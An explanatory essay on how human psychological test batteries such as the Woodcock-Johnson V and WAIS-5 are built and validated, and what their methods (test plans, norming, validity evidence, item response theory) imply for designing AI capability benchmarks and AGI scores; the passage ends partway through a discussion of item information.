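# Human test batteries and what they teach about measuring the capability of AI systems

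## What a test battery is and how one is made

A test battery is a set of separate tests that an examiner gives and scores together under fixed rules. Psychologists build batteries to measure attributes that nobody can observe directly, such as memory, reasoning or reading skill. Batteries date back to 1905, when the French psychologists Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a series of tasks of increasing difficulty to identify schoolchildren who needed extra help. Today clinicians use batteries to diagnose learning disabilities and dementia, schools use them to decide who gets special teaching, and armed forces use them to choose recruits and assign them to jobs. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) systems also need to measure abilities they cannot observe directly. They test their systems on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of questions or tasks, and usually report the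 share a system gets right.

All of these scores start as counts. Suppose a man solves 19 of 26 picture puzzles one morning. The psychologist who tested him wants to claim that he would do about as well on 26 other puzzles next week, that he reasons better than most people his age, and perhaps that he will cope with a technical course. The count alone supports none of these claims. Any support for them comes from the work that the test's makers did beforehand.

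Psychologists call the attribute a test is meant to measure, such as working memory, a construct, and they infer it from performance. An item is a single scored question or task. A subtest groups items of one kind, and a composite combines several subtests into one number, such as IQ. Reliability is the share of the variation in a group's scores that is not measurement error. Validity is how far evidence and theory support a particular interpretation and use of a score. A test can be reliable without being valid for its stated purpose. For example, a vocabulary quiz sold as a test of reasoning may rank people the same way every time.

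### From plan to manual

The Woodcock-Johnson V (WJ V), which the American publisher Riverside Insights released in 2025, is a good battery to follow from start to finish because its makers document so much of the process. *WJ V Technical Abstract* (LaForte, Dailey and McGrew, 2025) describes 60 tests of cognitive ability, spoken language and school achievement, for people from age 4 to past 90. LaForte and McGrew also helped write the battery, so this is an insiders' account.

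The team based the test plan on seven goals for the revision and on a theory of what there is to measure, the Cattell-Horn-Carroll taxonomy of cognitive abilities. The core of the cognitive battery is 14 tests, two for each of seven broad abilities. Eight of the 14 count equally toward a composite score called General Intellectual Ability. To choose the eight, the team had to decide what should not affect the composite. In the previous edition, it included Number Series, in which the examinee works out the missing number in a sequence. Users' feedback and some research suggested that people who were weak at mathematics were getting a lower general score for that reason alone. The team replaced Number Series with Matrices, in which the examinee finds the rule behind a pattern of figures and picks the piece that completes it.

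The next step is to write and revise the items. The WJ V team removed dated items, wrote new ones (on twenty-first-century science and technology, for example), revised artwork and clarified instructions. Reviewers then look for anything that could make an item hard for the wrong reason. For example, the publisher Pearson checks whether colour-blindness would affect performance on items in the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, whose fifth edition, the WAIS-5, is the other example battery used here. Pearson's *Test framework, revision goals, and general practice issues* describes showing draft items to experts and colour-blind people, copying the items in greyscale and running them through a simulation of each type of colour-blindness.

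The developers then pilot the draft items on a modest sample. For each item, they check what share of people got it right and whether those who did well on the rest of the test were more likely to do so. If they were not, the item is probably ambiguous or depends on something other than the construct, and the developers rewrite it or drop it. Such data also settle the rules for giving the test, which matter because scores depend on the conditions as well as the items. Pearson found that nearly everyone who solves a matrix puzzle on the WAIS-5 does so within 30 seconds, and that extra time did not help people of low ability, so that subtest has no strict time limit. On two other subtests, slower examinees do eventually succeed, and the time limits are strict. Some people score lower on repeating digits backwards if they have not first repeated digits forwards, so the forward task must come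 first.

Standardization means giving the finished test, under those fixed conditions, to a norm group, the sample of people whose scores are used to interpret later scores. LaForte and colleagues aimed to test 6,000 people in 24 age groups and tested 5,837 between February 2022 and August 2023. Because 60 tests are too many for one person to sit through, each person took about a third of them, in roughly three hours, and the statisticians used those results to generate plausible scores for the rest.

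The sample was meant to match the population of the United States by region, sex, race, ethnicity and education, but it did so unevenly. Adults without a high-school diploma made up 4.4% of the adult sample, against a target of 9.8%. Only nine of the 562 preschool children were Asian, which is 1.6% against a target of 5.3%. The team weighted the groups to restore the proportions, as is standard practice, but the weighted results for Asian preschoolers still rest on nine children. The team also used judgement in drawing smooth curves of how each ability grows and declines with age. When the curve it expected from theory conflicted with the scores that curve would give the sample, it kept the curve, reasoning that every sample represents the population imperfectly. For comparison, Pearson's *WAIS-5 "By the numbers"* (2025) reports a norm group of 2,020 people aged 16 to 90 for 20 subtests,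 with data collected in 2023 and 2024.

Three other studies accompanied the norming of the WJ V. One, with 1,430 people, supplied data to calibrate second versions of many tests and to check whether people score alike on both versions. Another compared the WJ V with rival batteries, and the third tested people who had a clinical diagnosis or a place in a programme for gifted children. Median reliability across age groups ranges from 0.76 for Oral Comprehension, in which the examinee supplies the missing word in a spoken passage, to 0.98 for a timed test of sentence reading. The eight-test composite reaches 0.97 because errors on separate tests partly cancel out. Reliability also depends on who takes the test. For a task of following spoken directions, it is 0.89 at ages 4 to 5 and 0.65 at ages 15 to 19.

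All of this goes into a technical manual, so that a psychologist who buys the battery can check whether it suits the case at hand. The publisher later repeats the process to make a new edition. The WJ V is the fifth edition since 1977. The WAIS-5 has 20 subtests, 15 from the previous edition and five new. Pearson kept the questions of one verbal subtest unchanged but updated the sample answers that examiners score against, because language and society had changed. Under the profession's rules, a psychologist who keeps using an old edition has to show that it is still as appropriate as the new one.

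### Why purpose decides design

The United States military gives the Armed Services Vocational Aptitude Battery (ASVAB) to people who want to enlist. Four subtests, on arithmetic, mathematics, word knowledge and reading, form the score that determines whether an applicant is eligible. The services combine subtests in other ways to decide which jobs a recruit may train for, which is why the battery also includes questions on electronics, cars and workshop tools. A question about what a torque wrench does belongs in the battery if it helps to predict who will finish a mechanics' course, even though it doesn't test a basic mental ability.

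A clinician assessing a struggling ten-year-old wants a profile of the child's abilities. The WJ V has norms for 144 comparisons between one of a person's abilities and another, and an examiner sits with the child, picks the tests relevant to the question and watches how the child works. The military has to test very large numbers of applicants, so it uses multiple-choice questions that a machine can score, and it most needs precision near the cut-off scores where decisions change. Neither battery would work well for the other's purpose, so whether a battery is good depends on what it is used for.

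### Two accounts of validity

The American Educational Research Association (AERA), the American Psychological Association and the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) jointly publish the field's main rulebook, the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*. According to Riverside Insights' *Measurement Invariance of the WJ V* (2025), the rulebook defines validity as how strongly theory and evidence back a particular reading of the scores for a proposed use. Validity is therefore a matter of degree and applies to an interpretation of the score, so the same test may be valid for one interpretation but not for another.

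The current edition dates from 2014. According to NCME's *Testing Standards*, it has been free to read since March 2021. In June 2024, AERA's *Members of the Joint Committee for the Revision of the Standards* announced the committee that is writing its replacement, and AERA and NCME were still collecting members' reactions to the committee's proposals at AERA's 2026 meeting. The 2014 edition offers little guidance on AI. In *Results from NCME Survey on Revisions to the Standards*, Zahner, Steedle and colleagues list AI and machine learning among the topics that testing professionals wanted the revision to address.

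The *Standards* distinguish five kinds of validity evidence. The first, content evidence, concerns whether the items cover the construct and nothing else, which experts usually judge. For the WJ V, an independent panel sorted the tests by the ability each one measures. The panel agreed completely with the makers on the broad ability for 46 of 60 tests, and on the narrow ability for 38. LaForte and colleagues include partial agreements and report 98% and 93%. The stricter count is more informative because it shows that the experts and the makers at least partly disagreed about the narrow ability measured by 22 tests.

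Evidence on response processes shows whether examinees reach their answers the way the test makers assume. Someone can get a matrix puzzle right by ruling out implausible options, without finding the rule. Researchers check by having people think aloud or by tracking their eye movements and response times. Evidence on internal structure comes from the pattern of correlations among items and subtests, which should match the theory behind the battery.

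Another kind of evidence comes from how scores relate to other variables. If the WJ V measures what its makers claim, its scores should agree with those of other batteries for the same constructs and differ between groups that theory expects to differ. LaForte and colleagues recruited 639 people to take parts of the WJ V and, within three weeks, parts of at least one rival test. To compare clinical groups, they tested 369 people, but some groups were small (20 children with an intellectual disability, 15 with a writing disability). The information on each diagnosis came from a parent or guardian. The makers warn against treating the results as precise descriptions of those groups.

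The fifth kind, the consequences of testing, is the most disputed. It concerns whether using the scores brings the benefits advocates promise, and whether it causes harm because of a flaw in the test. Consequences can shape a battery before anyone uses it. When Pearson cut the number of subtests used to calculate the WAIS-5's full-scale IQ from ten to seven, it cited closer ties to general intelligence and better prediction, but also said the seven-subtest version kept racial and ethnic differences in the score smallest.

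Few publishers collect all five kinds of evidence equally. Riverside Insights' summary of the evidence for the WJ V includes content, structural, and concurrent or criterion-related evidence, but not response processes or consequences. Independent reviews also lag behind publication. University of Nebraska–Lincoln's *Woodcock-Johnson V*, an entry in a long-running catalogue of such reviews, lists them as still pending.

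The Dutch psychometrician Denny Borsboom thinks this approach confuses validity with the evidence for it. According to Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a textbook chapter on evaluating AI systems, he calls a test valid for a construct if and only if the construct exists and variation in it causes variation in the responses. Whether a test is valid is then a fact about the world that doesn't depend on what anyone has shown. Correlation isn't enough to make a test valid. Shoe size predicts reading skill among children because both rise with age, but measuring a child's shoe size doesn't test reading. The consequences of using a test don't affect its validity either, so a thermometer is still valid if a hospital misreads it.

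Under Borsboom's strict definition of validity, no test of general intelligence is valid if intelligence is a bundle of separate abilities, however well the test predicts performance. An ASVAB composite could select excellent mechanics without measuring any single attribute. The definition also provides no way to check whether a test meets it, and scores alone can't show this because very different causal structures can produce identical scores. Stanford AIMS Lab therefore adopts Borsboom's definition and accumulates evidence to judge whether a test meets it. This is reasonable for most purposes, but it leaves open whether harm from using a test can count against the test's validity, and the two camps disagree about that.

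### How an AI benchmark is made

Most AI systems tested today are built on large language models. A large language model is a program with billions of adjustable numbers, which its developer sets by training the program to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. Further training teaches the model to answer questions and carry out tasks. To produce an answer, the model computes a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. The software picks one and adds it to the text, and the process repeats. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers.

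Answering a question does not change a model's stored numbers. An evaluator can therefore give a model the same item a thousand times without it remembering earlier attempts, and can run all 60 tests of a battery without tiring it. Psychologists cannot test people this way. However, the thousand answers all come from one examinee, so they show how steady its performance is but do not provide a population to compare it with.

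Researchers usually start a benchmark by picking a label, such as "reasoning" or "coding". They collect items from exam papers, websites or software repositories, or pay people to write them, and they fix an answer key. For the well-known benchmark MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, students gathered nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects from free online sources, including practice exams. Researchers then run models on the items. For coding, a program typically runs the model's code against a set of checks. The main score is the percentage correct, and a public ranking often follows.

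The usual process for making an AI benchmark omits steps that went into making the WJ V, starting with the first. Makers often name the construct without defining it, and there is no test plan. Stanford AIMS Lab observes that makers tend to use whatever data are available and frequently skip expert review, so a "reasoning" benchmark may contain only arithmetic word problems. Makers seldom run a pilot to find bad items before publication. Benchmarks usually have no norm group, and where human scores exist, they often come from a handful of specialists or paid volunteers. Many published scores come from a single run, with no estimate of error. Studies of whether the score predicts useful work come late or never, and few benchmarks have anything like a manual that states which uses the evidence supports. Practice varies, and some teams do hire specialists to check every answer.

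AI tests also often lack fixed conditions. Pearson's developers worried about the order of two tasks involving digits, whereas AI laboratories may each word and format the same questions differently. These differences matter because a question's layout can substantially change a model's answers, and many models favour certain positions among multiple-choice options, whatever the options contain.

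Better statistics would not close all of these gaps. Stanford AIMS Lab imagines a coding benchmark whose makers took the items from a popular tutorial site. Its rankings barely change from one run to the next, so it is highly reliable, but the top models are the ones that had the site in their training data. The benchmark measures memory for particular solutions. It fails as a test of coding ability on Borsboom's definition, because differences in coding ability don't cause the differences in scores.

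AI evaluators, however, are better placed than psychologists to check his second condition. Nobody can raise a person's reasoning ability on demand to see whether the test score rises too, but a developer can change a model's training data or training method and test it again. Stanford AIMS Lab proposes such interventions to probe what a benchmark responds to, but cautions that clean ones, which change only the ability in question, are rare.

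## Deciding what to measure and covering it

The makers of the WJ V took their list of abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) taxonomy and then decided how many tests to give each one. Some groups that evaluate AI systems have borrowed the same list, and others have written their own. The choice of list matters because a battery can't reveal a weakness in an ability it doesn't test.

### Where the human list comes from

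CHC sorts abilities into three levels. The bottom level has more than 80 narrow abilities, each close to a particular kind of task. Two of them are induction, which is working out a rule from examples, and associative memory, which is linking things that have no natural connection, such as a face and a name. The middle level groups the narrow abilities into broad ones. Induction belongs to fluid reasoning, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The top level is a single general ability, included because people who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on the others.

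The American psychologist John B. Carroll worked out the three levels in a 1993 book. He gathered more than 460 datasets from earlier research, each containing a group of people's scores on a set of tests, and reanalysed them all in the same way. He used factor analysis, a method for finding a few underlying dimensions that could explain why scores on many tests rise and fall together. Analysing the test scores gave him narrow dimensions. These correlated with one another, so he analysed them to get broad dimensions, and a further analysis led to one general dimension. He had to judge from the content of the tests whether dimensions in different datasets were the same.

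Kevin McGrew, one of the makers of the WJ V, merged Carroll's scheme with an older one by Raymond Cattell and John Horn, who had separated fluid reasoning from knowledge that people acquire through experience and schooling. The number of broad abilities depends on the version. Hernández-Orallo's *Identifying artificial intelligence capabilities* lists ten: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, quantitative ability, reading and writing, short-term memory, long-term memory, visual processing, auditory processing, processing speed and reaction time. McGrew's list, which *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) reproduces, has 16. The extra six are smell, touch, the sense of one's own movement, two kinds of physical skill, and specialist knowledge. Factor analysis can't find an ability that nobody tested, so these lists partly reflect what psychologists thought worth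 testing.

### From an ability to a set of tasks

A test plan turns the list into tasks. The core of the WJ V has two different tests for each broad ability, because no task measures only the ability it is meant to measure. Repeating digits backwards, for example, requires working memory but also good hearing and some ease with numbers.

Suppose there is no random error, and half of the variation in a group's scores on one such task comes from working memory and half from factors specific to that task. If the examiner averages the scores on two such tasks whose specific factors are unrelated, these factors partly cancel, and working memory accounts for two-thirds of the variation in the average. With four tasks it accounts for 80%. For *k* tasks the share is *k*/(*k* + 1).

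Averaging several tests cancels out their peculiarities only if those peculiarities differ. Four multiple-choice tests of reasoning all reward skill at eliminating bad options, so their average still reflects that skill. A good plan therefore varies the format as well as the content. For a broad ability, it also has to include more than one of the narrow abilities underneath, because otherwise a test of "memory" may measure only memory for word lists.

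### A score for general intelligence in machines

In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) applied this procedure to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term people use for very different things. Hendrycks's group defines AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They chose CHC because they consider it the best-validated model of human intelligence, and because nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests had moved towards it by the 2000s. McGrew co-wrote the paper, so it isn't an independent endorsement of CHC.

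"A Definition of AGI" derives ten domains from CHC's broad abilities. It leaves out physical abilities such as motor skill and touch because it is meant to measure the mind, not its sensors and limbs. Each domain is worth 10 points out of 100, to reward breadth. The paper reports scores for two OpenAI models.

| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
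| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Each domain's points are divided among narrower abilities. On-the-spot reasoning has 4 points for induction, 2 for deduction, 2 for working out what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for adaptation. One adaptation task is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the examinee has to discover a sorting rule from being told only "right" or "wrong". Some points go to things that intelligence tests don't grade in people. For example, three of the ten points for auditory processing depend on how natural the system's voice sounds and how smoothly it holds a conversation.

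Ten of the 30 points that separate the two models come from vision and hearing, where GPT-4 scored zero because, according to the paper, it could not process images or sound. Neither model scored any points for storing new long-term memories, which includes tasks such as recalling an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. A model retains nothing from one conversation to the next unless the surrounding software saves it. Developers often compensate by giving the model very long texts, such as a company's entire code, each time they use it. The paper describes this as a workaround that hides the missing ability and won't scale to work that takes weeks.

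These scores are now old. In August 2026 Hendrycks and colleagues still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5 on the project's website. (Some papers cite 58% for GPT-5, among them *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025). That was the figure in an earlier version.)

The score also lacks the fixed conditions of a human battery. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks and give examples, but no fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time and publish an estimate. The lack of a fixed set makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the answers, but two graders may give the same model different scores. A score of 100% also represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, not the average graduate.

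### How much the weights matter

Equal weights are easy to explain but hard to justify. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90% on speed and zero on long-term memory storage would still get 9 points for speed, and he doubts that a system unable to retain anything could count as generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues largely concede this, saying that a system with a total of 90% and no long-term memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They also say that other weights would be reasonable and that evaluators should report the whole profile alongside the total.

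The method of averaging matters just as much. The total is an arithmetic mean, so strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another. A geometric mean, which is the tenth root of the product of the ten scores, would give both models a total of zero because each has at least one score of zero.

When domains have equal weights, the number of domains affects the total. McGrew's list of 16 broad abilities counts long-term storage and retrieval as one, whereas the AGI score counts them as two, as does a 2018 revision of CHC. Merging the two into one domain, scored at their average, would raise GPT-5's total from 57% to 61%. The framework in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) also draws on CHC, but gives half the weight to sensing and movement. A system with perfect reasoning and no body would score 0.5 out of 1 on that framework, but could score 100% on the AGI scale.

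Psychologists face the same choices when they build a composite, but the choices matter less. People who are strong in one broad ability are usually fairly strong in the others, so changing the weights changes most people's scores only a little. GPT-5 has full marks in two domains and zero in another. With a profile that uneven, the overall score depends heavily on the weights, so reporting the profile, as the paper advises, is better than relying on its headline number.

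### Lists that start somewhere else

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, also lists ten abilities but draws more widely on experimental psychology and neuroscience. Eight are basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning and self-control. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine these basic faculties.

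The researchers propose testing each faculty with tasks that AI developers have not seen and that an independent party has checked. The tasks would come in several formats, since the quirks of one format can raise or lower scores. A representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school would take the same tests with the same instructions and tools. Each system's result for a faculty would be its position in the distribution of human scores.

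This is much closer to how psychologists norm a battery than a simple percentage correct is, but so far it is a plan, and the profiles in the paper are hypothetical. Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests of metacognition, attention, learning and social cognition. When Google announced the framework in the post *Measuring progress toward AGI*, it invited the public to design tests for five of the faculties in a competition on Kaggle, a website for data-science contests.

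Burnell and colleagues describe a system that beats the human median on all ten faculties as matching at least half of the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but few people are above the median on all ten. If the faculties were unrelated, only about one person in a thousand would be. They are related in people, so the real share would be higher, but still well below half. Such a system would therefore have a more even profile than most of the people it was compared with.

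Hernández-Orallo's chapter for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) presents 14 abilities that he and Karina Vold assembled in 2019 from five sources: the human taxonomies, research on animal cognition, the main areas of AI research, and two earlier lists of what a general AI should be able to do. Their main test for separating two abilities was whether a person, animal or machine could conceivably master one and fail at the other. Unlike in Carroll's approach, two abilities that always go together in people can still count as separate. The list includes navigation, communication, emotion and self-control, and the modelling of other minds. It leaves out processing speed, which Hernández-Orallo doesn't consider an ability. The ADeLe scales, which rate how much of each ability a question demands, later grew out of this approach.

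The OECD's AI Capability Indicators have nine scales, each with five levels that run from the capabilities easiest for AI to full human equivalence. They cover language, social interaction, problem solving, creativity, metacognition and critical thinking, knowledge and memory, vision, manipulation of objects, and robotic intelligence. Bortolaso (2025), in *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report*, lists consciousness as a tenth capability, but it has no published scale. According to OECD (2025), 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report and another 25 reviewed them.

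| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | Hernández-Orallo | OECD indicators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Three domains | One faculty, with working memory under executive functions | One ability | One scale, shared with knowledge and learning |
| Speed | One domain | Outside the ten, but worth measuring | Left out | No scale |
| Hearing | One domain | Part of perception | One ability | No scale |
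| Movement | Left out | Part of generation | Sensorimotor interaction, navigation | Manipulation, robotic intelligence |
| Metacognition | No domain | One faculty | One ability | One scale, shared with critical thinking |
| Social ability | Spread over several domains | One faculty | Several abilities | One scale |

Most of these differences arise because the measures have different purposes. OECD's *From PISA to AI* explains that the indicators should cover the abilities people use at work, and many jobs involve physical work. A later OECD paper matches the nine scales to the requirements of occupations and calculates how far current AI falls short of them. An index that left out movement would make a plumber's job look far more exposed to AI than it is. By contrast, Hendrycks and colleagues say that their score doesn't predict automation.

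Speed is a harder case because researchers disagree about whether it is an ability. In people, speed on simple tasks correlates with other mental abilities, so CHC includes it as one. Burnell and colleagues point out that an AI system's speed also depends on its hardware and network connection, so they would measure it for every faculty without making it a faculty of its own. That seems right, because a developer can double a system's speed by buying faster chips without improving its reasoning.

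### What benchmark makers do

Most benchmarks aim at one ability or application. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well benchmark makers had defined what they wanted to measure. The team began with 46,114 articles, published up to 2024, from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. A keyword search cut these to 2,189. A small language model then screened out off-topic articles, after the team had compared its decisions with human decisions on 50 articles. Expert reviewers, 29 in all, read the remaining 522 and kept 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one.

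For each article, the reviewers answered the same 21 questions about the phenomenon the makers wanted to measure, the tasks, the scoring and the claims. Two reviewers independently coded 46 of the articles. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. That is only moderate, so differences of a few percentage points between categories don't mean much.

The reviewers found that 78.2% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested. "Harmlessness" is a typical example. So only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely agreed definition. This is better than attaching a label without defining it, but a psychologist would expect to settle the definition before starting a test plan.

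Coverage was weaker. In 61.2% of the articles, the phenomenon combined several abilities, which ought to be measured separately. Around 12% of the benchmarks consisted entirely of questions that were easy to obtain. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, an American mathematics competition that bans calculators. Its questions use numbers that keep the arithmetic manageable, so a benchmark built from them can't show how well a model handles larger numbers. By the review's figures, at least 58% of the benchmarks used a single response format, such as multiple choice or short answers. Only 16.0% of the benchmark makers used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results.

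In 53.4% of the articles, the makers offered evidence that their benchmark measured what it was supposed to. The reviewers defined evidence generously, so a statement that the design better captured what users wanted could qualify, though it would count for little in the technical manual of a human test. The review does not cover benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to a conference, or any published since 2024.

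### Abilities that everyone shares

A more basic problem with borrowing the human list is that Carroll's method depends on differences between people. A correlation between two tests shows whether people who score above average on one also score above average on the other. If everybody gets full marks on one test, nobody is above average on it and there is no correlation to calculate. During piloting, test developers also tend to drop items that everybody gets right, because those items don't help to tell people apart. An ability that all healthy adults have to the same degree would therefore not show up in Carroll's 460 datasets, however much people rely on it.

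This does little harm when the examinee is a person, because the examiner can assume that the shared abilities are there. Hernández-Orallo gives the example of an employer who tests lorry drivers on their driving and assumes that they can understand an order from the boss, which can't be assumed of a machine. He adds that a human list may group different abilities because they happen to correlate in our species, or separate similar ones because different parts of the brain handle them.

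The objection applies to some abilities in the AGI score but not to others. The human list did reveal that the models lacked long-term memory, because people vary in how much they remember and psychologists therefore have a category for it. But one of the sample questions for common sense asks what happens if you drop a glass bottle on concrete, which would be useless in an IQ test because nearly every adult would get it right. Hendrycks and colleagues included common sense anyway and gave it 2 points, which both models earned in full.

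Burnell and colleagues went further and included the understanding that objects still exist when out of sight, noticing one's own mistakes, remembering where one learned something, and shifting attention to a sudden change. Psychologists know about these abilities mainly from experiments on how minds work and from studies of infants and patients, which don't aim to rank people by score. The researchers also ask for tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI systems. So the objection is sound against CHC as a complete list, but the designers of the AI frameworks have already added to it. They can't know that they have added enough, because they have to think of a missing ability before they can list it, and they often do so after seeing a system fail for lack of it.

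Defenders of the human list can reply that it only has to stop testers from overlooking whole areas, not describe how an AI system is organized. Burnell and colleagues take this position, saying that they judge what a system can accomplish and make no assumptions about the mechanism. A list that predates the systems has another advantage, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). If a favoured model fails a domain, nobody can drop that domain without openly revising the definition, so a system can't pass just because someone picked convenient domains. The paper also notes that covering many domains is different from coping with new conditions, which the AGI score doesn't require.

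The reply works as long as testers use the list only to decide what to test. The list doesn't justify treating two or three tasks as a measure of a whole ability. Two tests can stand for fluid reasoning in people because a century of data shows that people who do well on them tend to do well on other reasoning tasks. That relationship has to be established separately for an AI system. Hendrycks and colleagues go beyond coverage when they say they are investigating whether AI systems have the underlying narrow abilities that humans have, and when they compare intelligence to an engine limited by its weakest part. Those are claims about how the systems work, which a list of domains can't support. A tester who wants the list only for coverage would have to test each ability with more kinds of task than a human battery needs, and be cautious about adding up the results.

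## Calibrating items and choosing which to ask

Testing an ability with many kinds of task takes many items, and some items measure it much better than others. A question that everyone answers correctly doesn't distinguish between examinees, and one with a wrong answer key penalizes those who know most. Psychologists therefore calibrate items by giving them to a large group of people and estimating from the answers how hard each item is and how well it separates strong examinees from weak ones. They can then drop the bad items, compare people who answered different ones, and build short tests that measure almost as well as long ones.

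Short tests would also save AI evaluators a lot of money. Zhuang, Liu and colleagues (2025) say in *Position: AI Evaluation Should Learn from How We Test Humans* that running one large language model through HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, takes over 4,000 hours of graphics-processor time, or $10,000 in fees.

### Two numbers for every item

In item analysis, the oldest method, test makers pilot each item and measure the share of examinees who get it right and how strongly getting it right correlates with the total score.

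Suppose 60% of a group solve each of three items. On the first, 90% of the stronger half and 30% of the weaker half succeed, so the item separates them well. On the second, 60% of each half succeed, so the item adds only noise. On the third, 40% of the stronger half and 80% of the weaker half succeed, most likely because the answer key is wrong or the wording misleads people who know the subject.

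Both numbers depend on the group as well as the item. Nearly all adults can solve an arithmetic problem that 40% of ten-year-olds get wrong, so the share correct means little unless we know who took the test. Since the 1950s, psychometricians have used item response theory (IRT) to separate the difficulty of the items from the ability of the people taking them.

### The formula

IRT gives the probability that a particular examinee answers a particular item correctly. AI researchers mostly use the two-parameter logistic model:

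*P* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(*θ* − *b*)))

*P* is the probability of a correct answer, and exp is the exponential function. The examinee's ability is *θ* (theta), the item's difficulty is *b*, and its discrimination is *a*. Ability and difficulty are on the same scale, and they affect *P* only through the difference between them. When they are equal, *P* is one half.

The discrimination sets how fast *P* changes around that point. For an examinee one unit above an item's difficulty, *P* is 62% if *a* = 0.5, 73% if *a* = 1 and 88% if *a* = 2. One unit below, it is 38%, 27% and 12%. An item with a high *a* therefore goes from mostly wrong to mostly right over a short stretch of ability. (The Epoch Capabilities Index and METR's time horizon, two widely quoted measures of AI progress, use curves of the same shape.)

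On multiple-choice tests, even the weakest examinees get some items right by guessing. A three-parameter version adds a floor *c*, making the probability of a correct answer *c* + (1 − *c*)*P*. With four equally tempting options, *c* is about 0.25, but analysts estimate it from the data because badly written items are easier to guess. Zhuang and colleagues give an example of a medical question that an examinee can answer with little specialist knowledge.

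### Estimating people and items together

Before calibration, nobody knows the abilities or the item values. The analyst has only a table with a row for each examinee, a column for each item, and a 1 or 0 in each cell. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, use a common way to get both from the table:

1. Start with rough values for every ability and every item.
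2. Hold the item values fixed and find the ability that best fits each examinee's answers.
3. Hold the abilities fixed and find the *a* and *b* that best fit the answers to each item.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

The answers alone can't determine the scale's zero point or the size of its units. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty leaves all the probabilities unchanged. So does doubling both and halving every discrimination. Analysts usually fix the scale by giving the calibration group a mean ability of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. As Zhuang and colleagues explain, an ability of 1.6 then means 1.6 standard deviations above the average of that group. If analysts calibrate the items separately on students and on language models, a student's score of 1.6 can't be compared directly with a model's score of 1.6.

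Each new examinee also adds another unknown ability to estimate, so errors in the item values may persist no matter how large the group gets. Many analysts therefore assume a distribution of abilities and average over it when estimating the item values. *Assessing the Quality of AI-Generated Exams* (2025), which applies IRT to tests taken by students, assumes the usual bell curve.

### Equal scores, different abilities

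Suppose Anna and Ben take the same five calibrated items and each get three right.

| Item | Difficulty *b* | Discrimination *a* | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 2 | right | wrong |
| 2 | −1 | 0.5 | wrong | right |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | right | right |
| 4 | 1 | 2 | right | wrong |
| 5 | 1 | 0.5 | wrong | right |

Anna and Ben each solved three items, with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1. But the ability that makes Anna's answers most probable is 1.56, and for Ben it is −0.78. The estimates differ because Anna solved the items that separate people sharply, while Ben solved two that weaker people often get right and stronger people often miss.

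With this formula, the answers affect the estimate only through the total discrimination of the items solved, which is 5 for Anna and 2 for Ben. If all five items had the same discrimination, Anna and Ben would get the same estimate even if she had solved the three hardest items and he the three easiest. When everyone takes the same items, the two-parameter model gives no extra credit for difficulty, though people often assume that IRT does. Difficulty matters when two examinees answer different items, because solving three out of five hard items indicates higher ability than solving three out of five easy ones.

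Five items are far too few to show that Anna is better. The standard error, or typical size of the error in each estimate, is about 1.0 for her and 0.85 for him.

Whether Anna deserves the higher score also depends on what the score is for. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) points out that evaluators who switch from accuracy to IRT adopt a different theory of what capability is. Accuracy describes performance on a set of questions, whereas *θ* is defined by the formula. A company that needs only these five tasks done should treat Anna and Ben as equals, but one that wants to predict how they will do on other tasks has a reason to prefer *θ* if the formula fits the data.

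### How much an item tells you

An item is most useful when a small difference in ability makes a large difference to the answer. The slope of the item's curve, *aP*(1 − *P*), gives the size of that difference. The answer also varies by chance, with variance *P*(1 − *P*). Dividing the square of the slope by the variance gives the item's information:

*I* = *a*²*P*(1 − *P*)

When ability equals difficulty, *P*(1 − *P*) peaks at one quarter. An item with *a* = 2 then has information 4 × ¼ = 1, and an item with *a* = 0.5 has 0.25 × ¼ = 1/16, so the first item gives 16 times as much information as the second.

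That advantage shrinks as the examinee's ability moves away from the item's difficulty. For an examinee two units above it, the sharper item carries only 1.4 times as much information as the blunter one. At three units above, the blunter item carries almost four times as much as the sharper one, because the examinee is nearly certain to get the sharper one right. A test made only of sharp items of average difficulty would measure average people very well and everyone else badly.

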